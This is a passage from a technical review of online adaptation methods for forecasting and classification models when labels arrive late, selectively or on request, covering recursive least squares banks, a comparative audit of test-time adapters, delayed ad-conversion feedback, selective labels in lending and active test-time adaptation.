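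The forgetting factor λ determines how quickly old labels lose influence. A label n steps older than the newest has weight λⁿ, and the memory is roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps long. For hourly data, λ = 0.99 gives a memory of about four days, and λ = 0.999 gives one of about six weeks. With λ = 1, all labels count equally.

Forgetting also creates a risk, because a feature's entry in P grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step where the feature carries no information. If a feature that marks public holidays were zero for 1,000 hours, its entry would grow 23,000-fold at λ = 0.99, and the next holiday would almost completely overwrite its weight. Fentazi and colleagues therefore cap the average size of P's diagonal entries. The cap made little difference on datasets with few variables, but on the electricity data, with 321 variables, removing it raised the MSE of one filter from 5.96 to about 50 million.

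### The RLS-Bank

Fentazi and colleagues use RLS in their own method, the RLS-Bank. It fits a separate correction for each variable and each step of the horizon, so a 24-hour forecast of seven variables has 168 of them. Each uses four features:

- the frozen forecast;
- a constant;
- the latest observation, minus the average over the past day;
- the value one season earlier (for hourly data, at the same hour of the previous day), minus the same average.

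The weights start at 1, 0, 0 and 0, which reproduces the frozen forecast.

The last two features provide most of the benefit. On ETTm1 with PatchTST, a version that could only rescale and shift the frozen forecast had an MSE of 1.127, barely better than the frozen model's 1.138. Adding the other two features to a single filter lowered the MSE to 0.651. The filter learned from late labels how to use recent observations, which were available without delay.

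The right forgetting factor varies with the dataset and the delay, so the bank runs six filters, with λ from 0.99 to 1. For each value, the bank outputs the median of seven predictions, one from each filter plus the frozen forecast.

### Why choosing the best filter fails

A more obvious rule would be to use the filter with the lowest error so far. Fentazi and colleagues tested this rule with DLinear and a delay of 24 steps, the shortest fair delay. The table gives the MSE.

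| Dataset | Frozen | Best past score | Median | Best single filter in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 1.29 | 2.75 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| ETTm1 | 1.53 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weather | 1.41 | 10.52 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Electricity | 86.10 | 5.46 | 6.04 | 5.66 |
| Traffic | 1.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On ETTh2 and Weather, choosing a filter by its past score was much worse than leaving the model alone. When a filter starts to fail, the errors that would disqualify it arrive up to d steps late, and the rule keeps using it until then. Suppose the usual squared error is 1 and a failing filter is wrong by 10, a squared error of 100. Over 24 steps it adds 2,400 to the total, as much as 2,400 ordinary forecasts. Giving recent scores more weight barely helped, because those scores were late too.

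Taking the median of the forecasts doesn't require scores. If the frozen model forecasts 60 gigawatts and the filters forecast 61, 61, 62, 62, 63 and 300, the median is 62, whereas the average is about 96.

Leakage in the test hides this problem. With next-step updates, choosing by past score had an MSE of 0.93 on ETTh2, which looked better than the median's 1.01, and 0.62 on Weather.

Electricity is the exception. There the filter with the shortest memory was reliably the best, so a late score still pointed to the right one, and choosing by score beat the median by about 10%. (The frozen model's enormous error comes from training on only the first quarter of the data, before the level of demand changed.)

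The median fails when most of the filters are wrong in the same direction. This happened on Weather, where the median was 24% worse than the best single filter. The median can also make forecasts worse when the frozen forecast is already very good, because that forecast is only one of the seven values it is taken over.

### ELF: a second forecaster beside the first

Lee and colleagues' method, ELF, doesn't use the frozen forecast as a feature. It trains a separate linear forecaster on the incoming data and averages the two forecasts:

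forecast = w · frozen + (1 − w) · linear

The linear forecaster works on Fourier transforms of the past inputs and targets. It discards the high frequencies, which leaves fewer weights to fit. Least squares gives these weights exactly, and a matrix identity lets the program update them with new data without refitting from scratch.

The weight w depends on past errors. Each forecaster gets a score of exp(−ηS), where S is its total loss so far, and w is the frozen model's score divided by the sum of both scores. With η = 0.5, if the frozen model's total loss is 10 and the linear forecaster's is 8, w is 0.27. Because S covers the whole history, w reacts slowly. If the frozen model's total loss is 100 lower, the linear forecaster must make up the whole difference before the weights are equal. ELF therefore computes a second weight from recent losses only, and combines the slow and fast weights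 according to how well each has worked.

ELF's weights also rely on late errors, and Fentazi and colleagues argue that delay harms such mixing rules just as it harms selection. Yet their own version of ELF, which fits the linear forecaster with λ = 1 and weights the two forecasts by the inverse of their recent squared errors, did well under delay. Delay probably harms the bank more because it includes a filter with a short memory, which can suddenly fail badly. On Weather, this filter (λ = 0.99) had an MSE of 12.51, while the one with λ = 1 had an MSE of 0.66. ELF has no candidate with such a short memory.

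ELF needs only the frozen model's forecasts, so it also works when the forecaster is accessible only through an interface. Dai and colleagues designed ORCA (2026) for that case. Fentazi and colleagues describe ORCA as a linear correction of the model's errors, trained on stored past examples whose targets are now known.

### The cost of an update

Fentazi and colleagues measured the cost of each method for 24-step forecasts of seven variables.

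| Method | Adapted parameters | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| RLS-Bank | 4,032 | 0.056 ms |
| ELF, their version | 16,296 | About 7 ms |
| TAFAS | 9,914 | 5–7 ms |
| PETSA | 3,962 | About 8 ms |
| COSA | 5,047 | 20 steps of about 28 ms |
| DynaTTA | 11,196 | 139–158 ms |

PETSA has slightly fewer parameters than the bank but takes about 140 times as long per update, so parameter counts are a poor guide to speed. The bank updates at every step and most of the other methods once per batch, which narrows the gap in total computing time. ELF requires much more computation with many variables or long input windows, and Fentazi and colleagues ran it only on datasets with up to 21 variables. For a company that issues one forecast an hour, even DynaTTA's update time is negligible.

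## How much adaptation improves on a frozen forecaster

Most published accuracy figures for adapters come from their developers, whose tests differ in data, horizon and timing. In a 2026 audit, Fentazi and colleagues ran TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA under the same rules. All four lowered the average error on one of the five datasets. On the other four datasets, the only significant gain at any delay was half a percent, and every adapter significantly increased the error in at least one test.

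### The audit's design

Each adapter worked on a frozen PatchTST forecaster that read the last 96 steps, predicted the next 24 and issued a new forecast at every step. Complete targets became usable after 24, 48 or 96 steps (one, two or four days on hourly data). The researchers enforced these delays by changing when the released code treats a value as observed. With no extra lag, the adapters ran as published.

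The forecaster trained on the first 25% of each dataset, with another 5% used for validation and the remaining 70% as the test stream. For the two transformer datasets, this gave about six months of training data and 17 months of test data.

Two of the baselines need no trained model. Persistence repeats the last observed value for all 24 steps, and the seasonal-naive forecast repeats the values from the same time on the previous day.

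Forecast errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, so treating each step as independent evidence would make small differences look too certain. The researchers therefore used a block bootstrap. They computed the difference in squared error between two methods at every step, resampled this sequence 500 times in two-day blocks, and averaged each resample. They called a difference significant if the middle 95% of these averages excluded zero.

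The table gives the MSE at the shortest fair delay, 24 steps. An arrow marks a significant difference from the frozen model, down for lower error and up for higher. Each transformer dataset has three training runs, and an arrow there means all three agreed.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
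| Seasonal-naive | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 ↓ | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 ↑ | 0.412 ↓ |
| COSA | 1.024 ↓ | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 ↑ | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 ↑ | 0.787 ↑ | 6.622 ↑ | 0.460 ↑ |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 ↓ | 1.488 | 0.697 ↑ | 5.456 ↑ | Not run |
| ELF, their version | 0.562 ↓ | 1.065 | 0.610 | Not run | Not run |
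| RLS-Bank | 0.661 ↓ | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

### ETTm1: large gains over a weak forecaster

On ETTm1, DynaTTA cut the frozen model's error by 60%, COSA by 33%, TAFAS by 8% and PETSA by 1.5%, although PETSA's gain was significant in only one of the three runs. The protocol was fair, but the frozen model was easy to beat, with an error 58% higher than the seasonal-naive forecast's. The seasonal-naive forecast also had a lower error than TAFAS, PETSA and, at this delay, COSA.

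ELF's linear forecaster, which does not use the frozen model, did even better on its own, with an MSE of 0.515. Averaging in the frozen forecast raised the MSE to 0.562. So on the dataset where adaptation looks best, replacing the frozen forecaster would have worked better than correcting it.

Delay made little difference here. As the delay grew from 6 to 24 hours, the RLS-Bank's error rose only from 0.661 to 0.672, and TAFAS's error barely changed. This suggests that the forecaster kept making much the same mistakes, in which case an old label is nearly as useful as a new one. COSA even improved when an extra lag of 24 steps switched off its partial-target updates.

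On this dataset, DynaTTA was the only published method that significantly outperformed the RLS-Bank, with a 7% improvement at the shortest delay. At longer delays, the two performed about the same. Each DynaTTA update takes about 2,500 times as long, though it updates less often. One pass over the 17 months of data took DynaTTA 438 seconds and the RLS-Bank about 3. The difference matters mainly when there are thousands of series, though DynaTTA was already too slow to run on Traffic's 862.

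### The other four datasets

On ETTh2, persistence had a lower error than the frozen model and all four published adapters. Longer delays made most corrections worse:

| MSE on ETTh2 | 24 steps | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.373 | 1.373 | 1.373 |
| TAFAS | 1.386 | 1.405 | 1.399 |
| COSA | 1.734 | 1.878 | 2.130 |
| RLS-Bank | 1.508 | 1.570 | 1.746 |
| ELF, their version | 1.065 | 1.151 | 1.333 |

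At 96 steps, COSA's error was 55% higher than the frozen model's, and the difference was significant in every run. The RLS-Bank was also significantly worse than the frozen model in every run at 48 and 96 steps, and significantly worse than TAFAS at 96 steps. Using the median of its filters gives no protection when most of them are wrong. ELF can fall back on the frozen forecast, and its error at 96 steps was about the same as the frozen model's.

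A difference can be large on this dataset without being statistically significant. At 24 steps, COSA's error was already 26% higher than the frozen model's. In one run, the interval for the increase ran from −0.07 to +0.86, probably because a few bad periods account for much of the error. Fentazi and colleagues also describe their own bank as indistinguishable from the frozen model at this delay, although their detailed results show it was significantly worse in one of the three runs.

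All four published adapters raised the error on Electricity at the shortest delay, by 1% (TAFAS), 15% (DynaTTA), 16% (COSA) and 39% (PETSA). At longer delays, TAFAS matched the frozen model and the other three were still worse. The RLS-Bank made no significant difference at any delay.

On Weather, PETSA raised the error by 20% and DynaTTA by 6%, while TAFAS and COSA had almost no effect. ELF and the RLS-Bank were significantly better than the frozen model there, by 7% to 9%, but only at the two longer delays.

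TAFAS achieved the half-percent gain on Traffic at the shortest delay. At longer delays, it did just under 1% worse than the frozen model. Outside ETTm1, the audit includes about 45 comparisons between a published adapter and the frozen model. With 95% intervals, about one of these would show a significant gain by chance alone, so the Traffic result is weak evidence of any benefit.

### Why measured gains vary so much

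The frozen forecaster's training can matter more than the choice of adapter. Fentazi and colleagues also trained their own PatchTST and compared it with one trained by the published recipe on the same data and split.

| Frozen PatchTST, MSE | Their own training | Published training |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 6.80 | 1.37 |
| ETTm1 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| Electricity | 119.6 | 4.76 |

On the Electricity dataset, the RLS-Bank paper's own PatchTST had about 25 times the error of the published PatchTST before adaptation. The RLS-Bank did not improve the published model. It cut the error of the paper's own model by 95%, to 5.71, but this was still worse than the error of the properly trained published model without adaptation.

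The percentage gain over a frozen model therefore depends heavily on how bad that model was. Adaptation can also change which forecaster is best. In the researchers' own training runs on ETTm1, frozen PatchTST had a lower error than frozen DLinear (1.138 against 1.534), but with the RLS-Bank added, DLinear had the lower error (0.557 against 0.644).

A corrector's accuracy also depends on its input features. The bank uses the latest observation and the value from a day earlier, and the audit trained a linear corrector on the same features by gradient descent. On the published ETTm1 forecaster, this corrector had an error of 0.698, close to the bank's 0.661 and half that of TAFAS. So most of the bank's lead over TAFAS on this dataset comes from its inputs rather than its exact least-squares updates. But those updates are more reliable than gradient descent, which gave an error of 1.963 on ETTh2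 and diverged on Electricity.

Leakage distorts comparisons most for adapters that react quickly. The next table shows results for single filters from the bank on ETTm1, with the researchers' own PatchTST. Each filter's memory depends on its forgetting factor λ.

| λ | Approximate memory | MSE, next-step updates | MSE, real delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 0.650 | 0.656 | 1% |
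| 0.999 | 10 days | 0.604 | 0.651 | 8% |
| 0.995 | 2 days | 0.525 | 0.712 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 1 day | 0.458 | 0.806 | 76% |

A researcher who tuned the filter with next-step updates would choose the shortest memory, which is the worst of the four in real use. On ETTh2, a correction that adds a moving average of recent errors had an MSE of 0.63 with leakage and 1.32 without. Persistence had an MSE of 1.12 on the same data, so the correction beat persistence only with leakage.

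Even without leakage, the best settings depend on the delay. For one gradient-trained corrector on ETTh2, a learning rate that started at 0.001 and slowly fell gave an MSE of 1.134 at a delay of 24 steps, better than the 1.169 from a constant rate of 0.0001. At a delay of 96 steps, the constant rate did better, with 1.258 against 1.309. An adapter tuned for the shortest delay may therefore have a learning rate that is too high when labels take longer to arrive.

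### How far the audit can be trusted

Fentazi and colleagues developed the RLS-Bank, so they had an interest in the published methods doing badly. But they report the datasets on which their method made forecasts worse, and they include ELF, a rival method that beat the RLS-Bank on ETTm1 and ETTh2. The choice of settings for the published adapters is a more serious concern.

The main results use the default settings in COSA's code. A script released with that code has more cautious settings, including 3 gradient steps per update instead of 20. The researchers compared the two sets of settings in an extra test on one training run.

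| MSE, one run | Frozen | COSA default, 24 steps | COSA default, 96 steps | COSA script, 24 steps | COSA script, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 1.236 | 1.529 | 1.995 | 1.236 | 1.235 |
| ETTm1 | 1.668 | 1.033 | 0.938 | 1.184 | 1.256 |

With the script's settings, COSA no longer does harm on ETTh2. Fentazi and colleagues write that all their conclusions on the transformer datasets hold against the stronger configuration, but their finding of harm on ETTh2 does not. They also argue that neither configuration is defensible on both datasets. That seems too strong a criticism of the cautious one, which did no harm on ETTh2 and still cut the error on ETTm1 by 25% to 29%. An operator who couldn't tell in advance which kind of data to expect would have good reason to choose it.

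All four adapters came from COSA's repository, which includes copies of the other three. The audit did not try alternative settings for PETSA or DynaTTA, so their poor results may partly reflect default settings that suit neither the data nor the short horizon.

Because of the unusual split, the forecaster was trained on six months of transformer data, so the test included seasons it had not been trained on. This gave the adapters more error to correct, which makes the lack of gains outside ETTm1 more striking. But the errors were also larger and longer-lasting than the adapters' developers had in mind when they chose the settings.

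The audit's 24-step horizon is short for these methods, which their developers mostly tested at 96 to 720 steps. The audit also covers only one deep forecaster, with a single training run each for Weather, Electricity and Traffic. The bootstrap uses two-day blocks, so it misses correlation that lasts longer, and some intervals may be too narrow as a result.

None of these limits undermines the audit's recommendations on method:

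- never update on targets that have not matured, and report results at the shortest fair delay and at least one longer one;
- show persistence, the seasonal-naive forecast and the frozen model in the same table as the adapters;
- include a simple linear corrector, such as ELF or the RLS-Bank;
- report the cost of adaptation and how the forecaster was trained.

Comparing the frozen model with a seasonal-naive forecast would have been enough to show how weak the model was on ETTm1. It would also help to require results at more than one horizon, because the size of the gain depends on the horizon.

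### Smaller but steadier gains in another test

Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion when they tested their FAC module against TAFAS and PETSA. In their test the adapters learned only from matured targets, whereas those in the audit also kept their updates on partial targets. They trained each forecaster on 70% of the data, used 10% for validation and tested on the last 20%. On the hourly transformer datasets, ETTh1 and ETTh2, each of the three adapters had a lower error than the frozen model for all five forecasters and all four horizons, a total of 120 comparisons.

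The gains were modest. These are the average reductions in MSE on ETTh2, over the five forecasters:

| Horizon | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 192 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 336 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| 720 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |

The two studies hardly disagree about TAFAS. In Wang and colleagues' test, its gain shrinks steadily as the horizon shortens and is below 1% at 96 steps, so little would remain at 24. The audit found a 1% higher error with TAFAS, but the difference was not significant. Both studies found clearer gains on ETTm1, where TAFAS cut the error by an average of 4.5% at 96 steps in Wang and colleagues' test and by 8% at 24 steps in the audit.

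PETSA's results are harder to reconcile. With PatchTST on ETTh2, it improved on the frozen model by 0.1% to 2.1% in Wang and colleagues' test but was 5% worse in the audit. The different data splits may be one reason. Wang and colleagues trained the forecaster on about 17 months of data, covering every season, and tested it for about five months. In the audit, the forecaster had seen only half a year of data and PETSA had to keep it accurate for 17 months, which is harder than making small corrections to a sound model. Different settings could also explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues took theirs from the methods' official code.

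The datasets also differ. Wang and colleagues did not test Electricity or Traffic, and the audit found all four adapters harmful on Electricity. They reported no significance intervals or naive forecasts, so it isn't clear how many of the smallest gains would hold up. Still, errors were lower in all 120 comparisons, which is unlikely to be noise even though the comparisons share data and forecasters.

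The 70/10/20 split is closer to practice for an operator who trains on all the available history and retrains occasionally. Such an operator can realistically expect adaptation to reduce MSE by roughly 1% to 7%, with larger reductions at longer horizons. Because MSE squares the errors, a 2% reduction means typical errors shrink by about 1%. That could still be worthwhile in electricity forecasting, where even a 1% improvement saves a utility a significant amount of money.

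### Severe shifts that did little harm

An adapter can help only if the frozen model makes mistakes that the adapter can correct, and a large change in the data doesn't always cause such mistakes. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested this on road traffic with two frozen foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. It compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and one set of sensors with another elsewhere in the same network.

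They measured the severity of each shift mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two sets of readings of the same size, this is the average gap between readings of the same rank when both sets are sorted. If a sensor counts 10, 20 and 30 cars on weekdays and 5, 10 and 15 at weekends, the gaps are 5, 10 and 15, so the distance, their average, is 10.

The next table shows this distance alongside the change in average absolute forecast error. Distances are comparable only within a dataset, because METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speeds, while LargeST-SD records vehicle counts.

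| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
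| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The error fell in seven of the nine cases. The move to off-peak hours was the most severe shift in every dataset, yet both models became more accurate under it. On LargeST-SD, the mildest shift reduced accuracy the most.

Part of the explanation lies in how these models treat their inputs. They subtract the mean m of the input window, divide by its standard deviation s, make a forecast g on this common scale and then reverse the steps:

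f(x) = s · g((x − m)/s) + m

If every input is multiplied by a positive number a and then increased by b, the standardised window stays the same, so f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b. Suppose a new factory adds a constant 2 gigawatts to a grid's demand. Once the whole input window comes from after the factory opens, the forecast also rises by 2 gigawatts. The Wasserstein distance is 2, but the forecast error is unchanged, so an adapter would have no added error to correct.

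This protection is incomplete because the standardised inputs do change while the window mixes days from before and after the opening. Normalisation also can't correct a change in the daily pattern of demand, such as the loss of the usual rise from Sunday to Monday during the French lockdown.

A lower absolute error in off-peak traffic doesn't prove that the shift was harmless, because off-peak traffic is lighter and easier to predict. On LargeST-SD, Chronos-2's off-peak error fell by 34% when measured in vehicles but rose by 63% relative to the volume of traffic. Bishi and colleagues instead measured how much of its advantage over a simple historical average each model lost, and found almost no correlation between that loss and the severity of the shift (0.02). It is safe to conclude only that severity is a poor guide to where adaptation is needed.

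### A mild shift that adaptation could not repair

The weekend failure on LargeST-SD occurred mostly on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. Its input window covers a little over five days, so on a Saturday it contains almost only weekdays, while on a Sunday it includes Saturday. This probably explains much of the difference.

Bishi and colleagues tried to fix the failure by adapting Chronos-2 using only its inputs. They prepared an adapter on weekday data, and it then took one self-supervised gradient step on each input window. The adapter lowered the training loss by 13% on weekdays it had not trained on, but it raised the average error at weekends from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes.

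Choosing a model by type of day was much simpler and worked better. The calendar shows in advance whether a forecast falls on a weekend, so the researchers used labelled validation data to choose one model for weekdays, Chronos-2, and another for weekends, the historical average. This lowered the weekend error to 21.6. Graph WaveNet, a forecaster trained on all days of the week, had a weekend error of 16.2. The researchers also trained it on equally small samples with and without weekends. Its weekend error was 15.4 with them and 29.3 without, so weekend examples mattered more than the amount of data.

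This result comes from one adapter on one dataset, and the adapter's preparation left out the days on which it failed. Bishi and colleagues also did not test an adapter that learns from delayed labels. Such an adapter would have the correct labels from earlier Saturdays, but it would need to retain them, because on a Saturday morning the newest labels come from Friday and the most useful ones are a week old.

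## Feedback that is incomplete, requested or only a score

Demand forecasting is an easy case, because every true value arrives after a known delay. In advertising, some true values arrive weeks later than others, and in lending, some never arrive. Some models get a true value only when someone pays for it, and others get only a score for their output, without the correct answer.

### Sales that have not happened yet

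Suppose 10% of clicks on an advertisement eventually lead to a sale, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 7 days. The share of these sales that happen within t days of the click is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/7)

After 3 days, 35% of the eventual sales have happened, so only 3.5% of clicks have led to a sale. A model that treats all the other clicks as failures estimates the sale rate at about a third of its true value. The percentage of clicks with a sale rises to 6.3% after 7 days and 9.9% after 30, but a model that waits that long trains on old advertisements. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) reports from work at Twitter that delaying model updates by even five minutes can badly hurt performance.

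A 10% conversion rate with slow sales and a 3.5% rate with instant sales can produce the same 3-day count. Any correction therefore also requires an estimate of how long sales take, which can only come from older clicks.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, fitted two models together, one for the probability p that a click ever leads to a sale and one for the delay. With an exponential delay of rate λ, a sale after d days has likelihood

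p · λe^(−λd)

and a click with no sale after e days has likelihood

(1 − p) + p · e^(−λe)

The two terms in the second formula cover clicks that will never lead to a sale and clicks that will lead to one later. In the example, a click with no sale after 3 days still has a 6.7% chance of producing one, not far below the original 10%. After 14 days the chance is 1.5%, so the click is almost certainly a failure.

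Ktena and colleagues also tested methods that re-weight the examples and need no delay model. Every example enters training immediately as a negative, and the program adds a positive copy if the user responds later. At a true response rate p of 10%, 100 clicks eventually produce 100 negatives and 10 positives, so the positive share is 9.1%. Multiplying the loss by 1 + p = 1.1 for positives and by (1 − p)(1 + p) = 0.99 for negatives changes the ratio to 11 to 99, which restores the 10% share. In live tests, the best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than an uncorrected loss.

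These weights are right only if late positives arrive at their usual rate. When a promotion starts, clicks jump at once and the sales follow days later, so the model first trains on far too many negatives. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore wait before giving a click its first label (*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, 2020). After a 3-day wait, the weights in the example are 1.07 and 0.99. A longer wait produces fewer false negatives but makes the data older.

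The weights depend on two probabilities, which Yang and colleagues estimate with classifiers trained on clicks old enough (for instance, 30 days) to have final labels. The correction can therefore become outdated. If buyers start taking longer to decide, the weights stay wrong until the classifiers are trained on clicks made after the change.

*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) groups sales by how long after the click they happen and trains a separate model for each group. There is one for the first day, one for the second day and so on, up to one for days 8 to 30. Only the models for late sales have to learn from old clicks.

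*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses different evidence to update the sale probability p and the delay distribution F, where F(t) is the share of eventual sales that arrive within time t of the click. One hour after a click, the system updates p on whether a sale has happened yet, using p · F(1 hour) as the prediction. Sales that arrive later update only F. However, the delays of today's sales also reflect past traffic. If clicks tripled yesterday, many of today's sales will have one-day delays even though buyers are no faster than before. TWICE corrects for this using the number of sales it expected from clicks of each age.

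Li and colleagues compared methods on 15.6 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo and 174 million from an industrial dataset. The naive model in the table gives each click a permanent label after one hour. The oracle trains on final labels that no live system could have. MISS, the strongest earlier method, combines predictions made over several observation periods.

| Method | Log loss, Criteo | Share of gap closed, Criteo | Share of gap closed, industrial data |
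|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.3996 | 0% | 0% |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.3970 | 24% | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues' weights | 0.3939 | 54% | 39% |
| MISS | 0.3922 | 70% | 69% |
| TWICE | 0.3901 | 90% | 90% |
| Oracle | 0.3890 | 100% | 100% |

The whole gap on Criteo is less than 3% of the log loss, but small gains matter at this scale. In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic on the video platform Kwai, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% over a system that already corrected for delay. Predicted sales rose from 96.1% to 99.0% of actual sales.

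### Outcomes seen only for some cases

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call the labels it receives selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which cases get a label. Medicine has the same problem when only patients sent for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that who gets tested depends on the patient's characteristics, the clinician's judgement and the resources available.

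Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for loans, and 300 of them would default if approved. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 400 who make the best impression, of whom 40 default. The data contain no record of the interviews, so a model that adapts to the repayments learns a default rate of 10% for people with short histories. If the lender then lets the model decide, the model may approve all 1,000, in which case 30% will default.

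Every label in this example is correct and none is stale. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selective labels can look like a change in p(y | x). An adapter would respond to this apparent concept shift even though the applicants had not changed.

Refusing too many applicants is harder to correct. If a recession leads a model to refuse every self-employed applicant, there will be no new labels for that group to show that its default rate has recovered.

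*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which learning only from accepted cases drives a model to an extreme. The model accepts only cases with x = 1, all of which have a positive outcome. With no negative outcomes in the data, raising the model's single parameter always lowers the loss, so training pushes it to the highest value allowed. Checking the loss on recent labels would not reveal the problem, since that loss keeps falling. Similarly, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests on real loan data from approved applicants systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of lending algorithms for applicants as a whole.

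Without further assumptions, the lender's records show only that the true default rate is between 4% and 64%, because 40 of the 1,000 applicants defaulted and 600 have unknown outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. Among people with the same recorded data, approval must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The lender could then weight each approved applicant by one over the probability of approval. The interviews break the first condition, so weighting doesn't correct the estimate, which is still 10% when each of the 400 approved applicants gets a weight of 2.5.

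Another remedy fills in the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the label

ỹ = a·y + (1 − a)·ŷ

where a is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the others, and ŷ comes from a predictor. If that predictor has learned only from accepted applicants, it will give the refused ones a 10% default rate too. Lenders call this kind of estimate reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites tests by Crook and Banasik, who found that its assumption holds only under narrow conditions.

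Collecting some of the missing outcomes is more reliable. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* does this for a program that trades on decentralised exchanges, by continuing to record the market after the program rejects a trade. A lender cannot observe the outcome of a loan it never made, but it could approve a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. In the example, that means 30 loans and about 13 defaults. Because the lender approved one in 20 of these applicants, it counts each default 20 times, which gives 260 among the refused applicants and 300 overall, the correct total. With only 30 loans, the estimated overall default rate of 30% has a standard error of about 5 points. The lender also bears the losses from the 13 defaults.

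### Labels bought on request

A missing image label is much cheaper, since somebody only has to look at the picture. Active test-time adaptation requests labels for a few test inputs and combines them with the unlabelled rest:

L = λ₁ · (loss on requested labels) + λ₂ · (entropy of predictions)

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024) sets out a protocol of this kind. Its method, HILTTA, typically uses three labels per batch, while EATTA, from *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), uses one.

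The picture with the most uncertain prediction may be too ambiguous for one requested label to help much. The SimATTA method uses entropy and clustering to find representative pictures, while EATTA looks for pictures whose predictions change a lot when their features change slightly.

These methods request labels in every batch. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, also choose when to ask:

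1. The program counts the confident (low-entropy) predictions in the new batch.
2. It requests a label if this count is high compared with recent batches. The threshold falls when the program has spent fewer labels than its budget allows, and rises when it has spent more.
3. It compares the model's predictions with those of a slow moving average of the same model, and asks about the picture where they differ most.

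The second step favours batches the model already handles fairly well, where it should learn more easily from a correction. The third finds images on which the model's predictions are still changing.

With one label per batch of 64 pictures, WISE-ATTA had an average error of 53.3% on a continuous stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures, compared with 54.6% for EATTA and 56.9% for ETA, the best method without labels. The first few labels helped the most. On ImageNet-K, a set of sketches, labelling one picture in every fifth batch, or one in 320, cut a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%.

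All these results assume that the annotator answers immediately. In an appendix, Huzaifa and colleagues delayed each answer by up to 200 batches, with one label for every two batches. The table gives WISE-ATTA's percentage error for a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and for the transformer. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of objects, such as paintings.

| Delay in batches | ResNet, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-R | ResNet, ImageNet-K | Transformer, ImageNet-K |
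|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3 | 43.4 | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| 50 | 52.9 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| 100 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| 150 | 54.6 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 92.2 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 93.0 |

For the transformer on sketches, labels that arrived 50 batches late were already slightly worse than no labels, and labels that arrived 200 batches late ruined the model. EATTA failed in the same way, with its error rising from 60.3% to 89.1%. The ResNet lost very little accuracy, and even at the longest delay its error on ImageNet-R was 54.6%, against 58.0% without labels. Fifty batches are 3,200 pictures, which a camera recording 30 frames per second produces in under two minutes.

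Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that late labels do harm once the model has moved too far from its state when the labels were requested. The model keeps minimising entropy until the labels arrive. The label of an old sketch is still right and the new pictures are still sketches, so the label isn't stale in the way an old demand figure is. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The transformer may also be unstable on this dataset, since CoTTA, which uses no labels, reached an error of 98.2% there.

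Pausing the entropy steps until the labels arrive would help settle the question, and might also fix the problem. With immediate labels, skipping these steps on batches where no labels were requested raised WISE-ATTA's average error by only 0.1 points.

### A yes or a no

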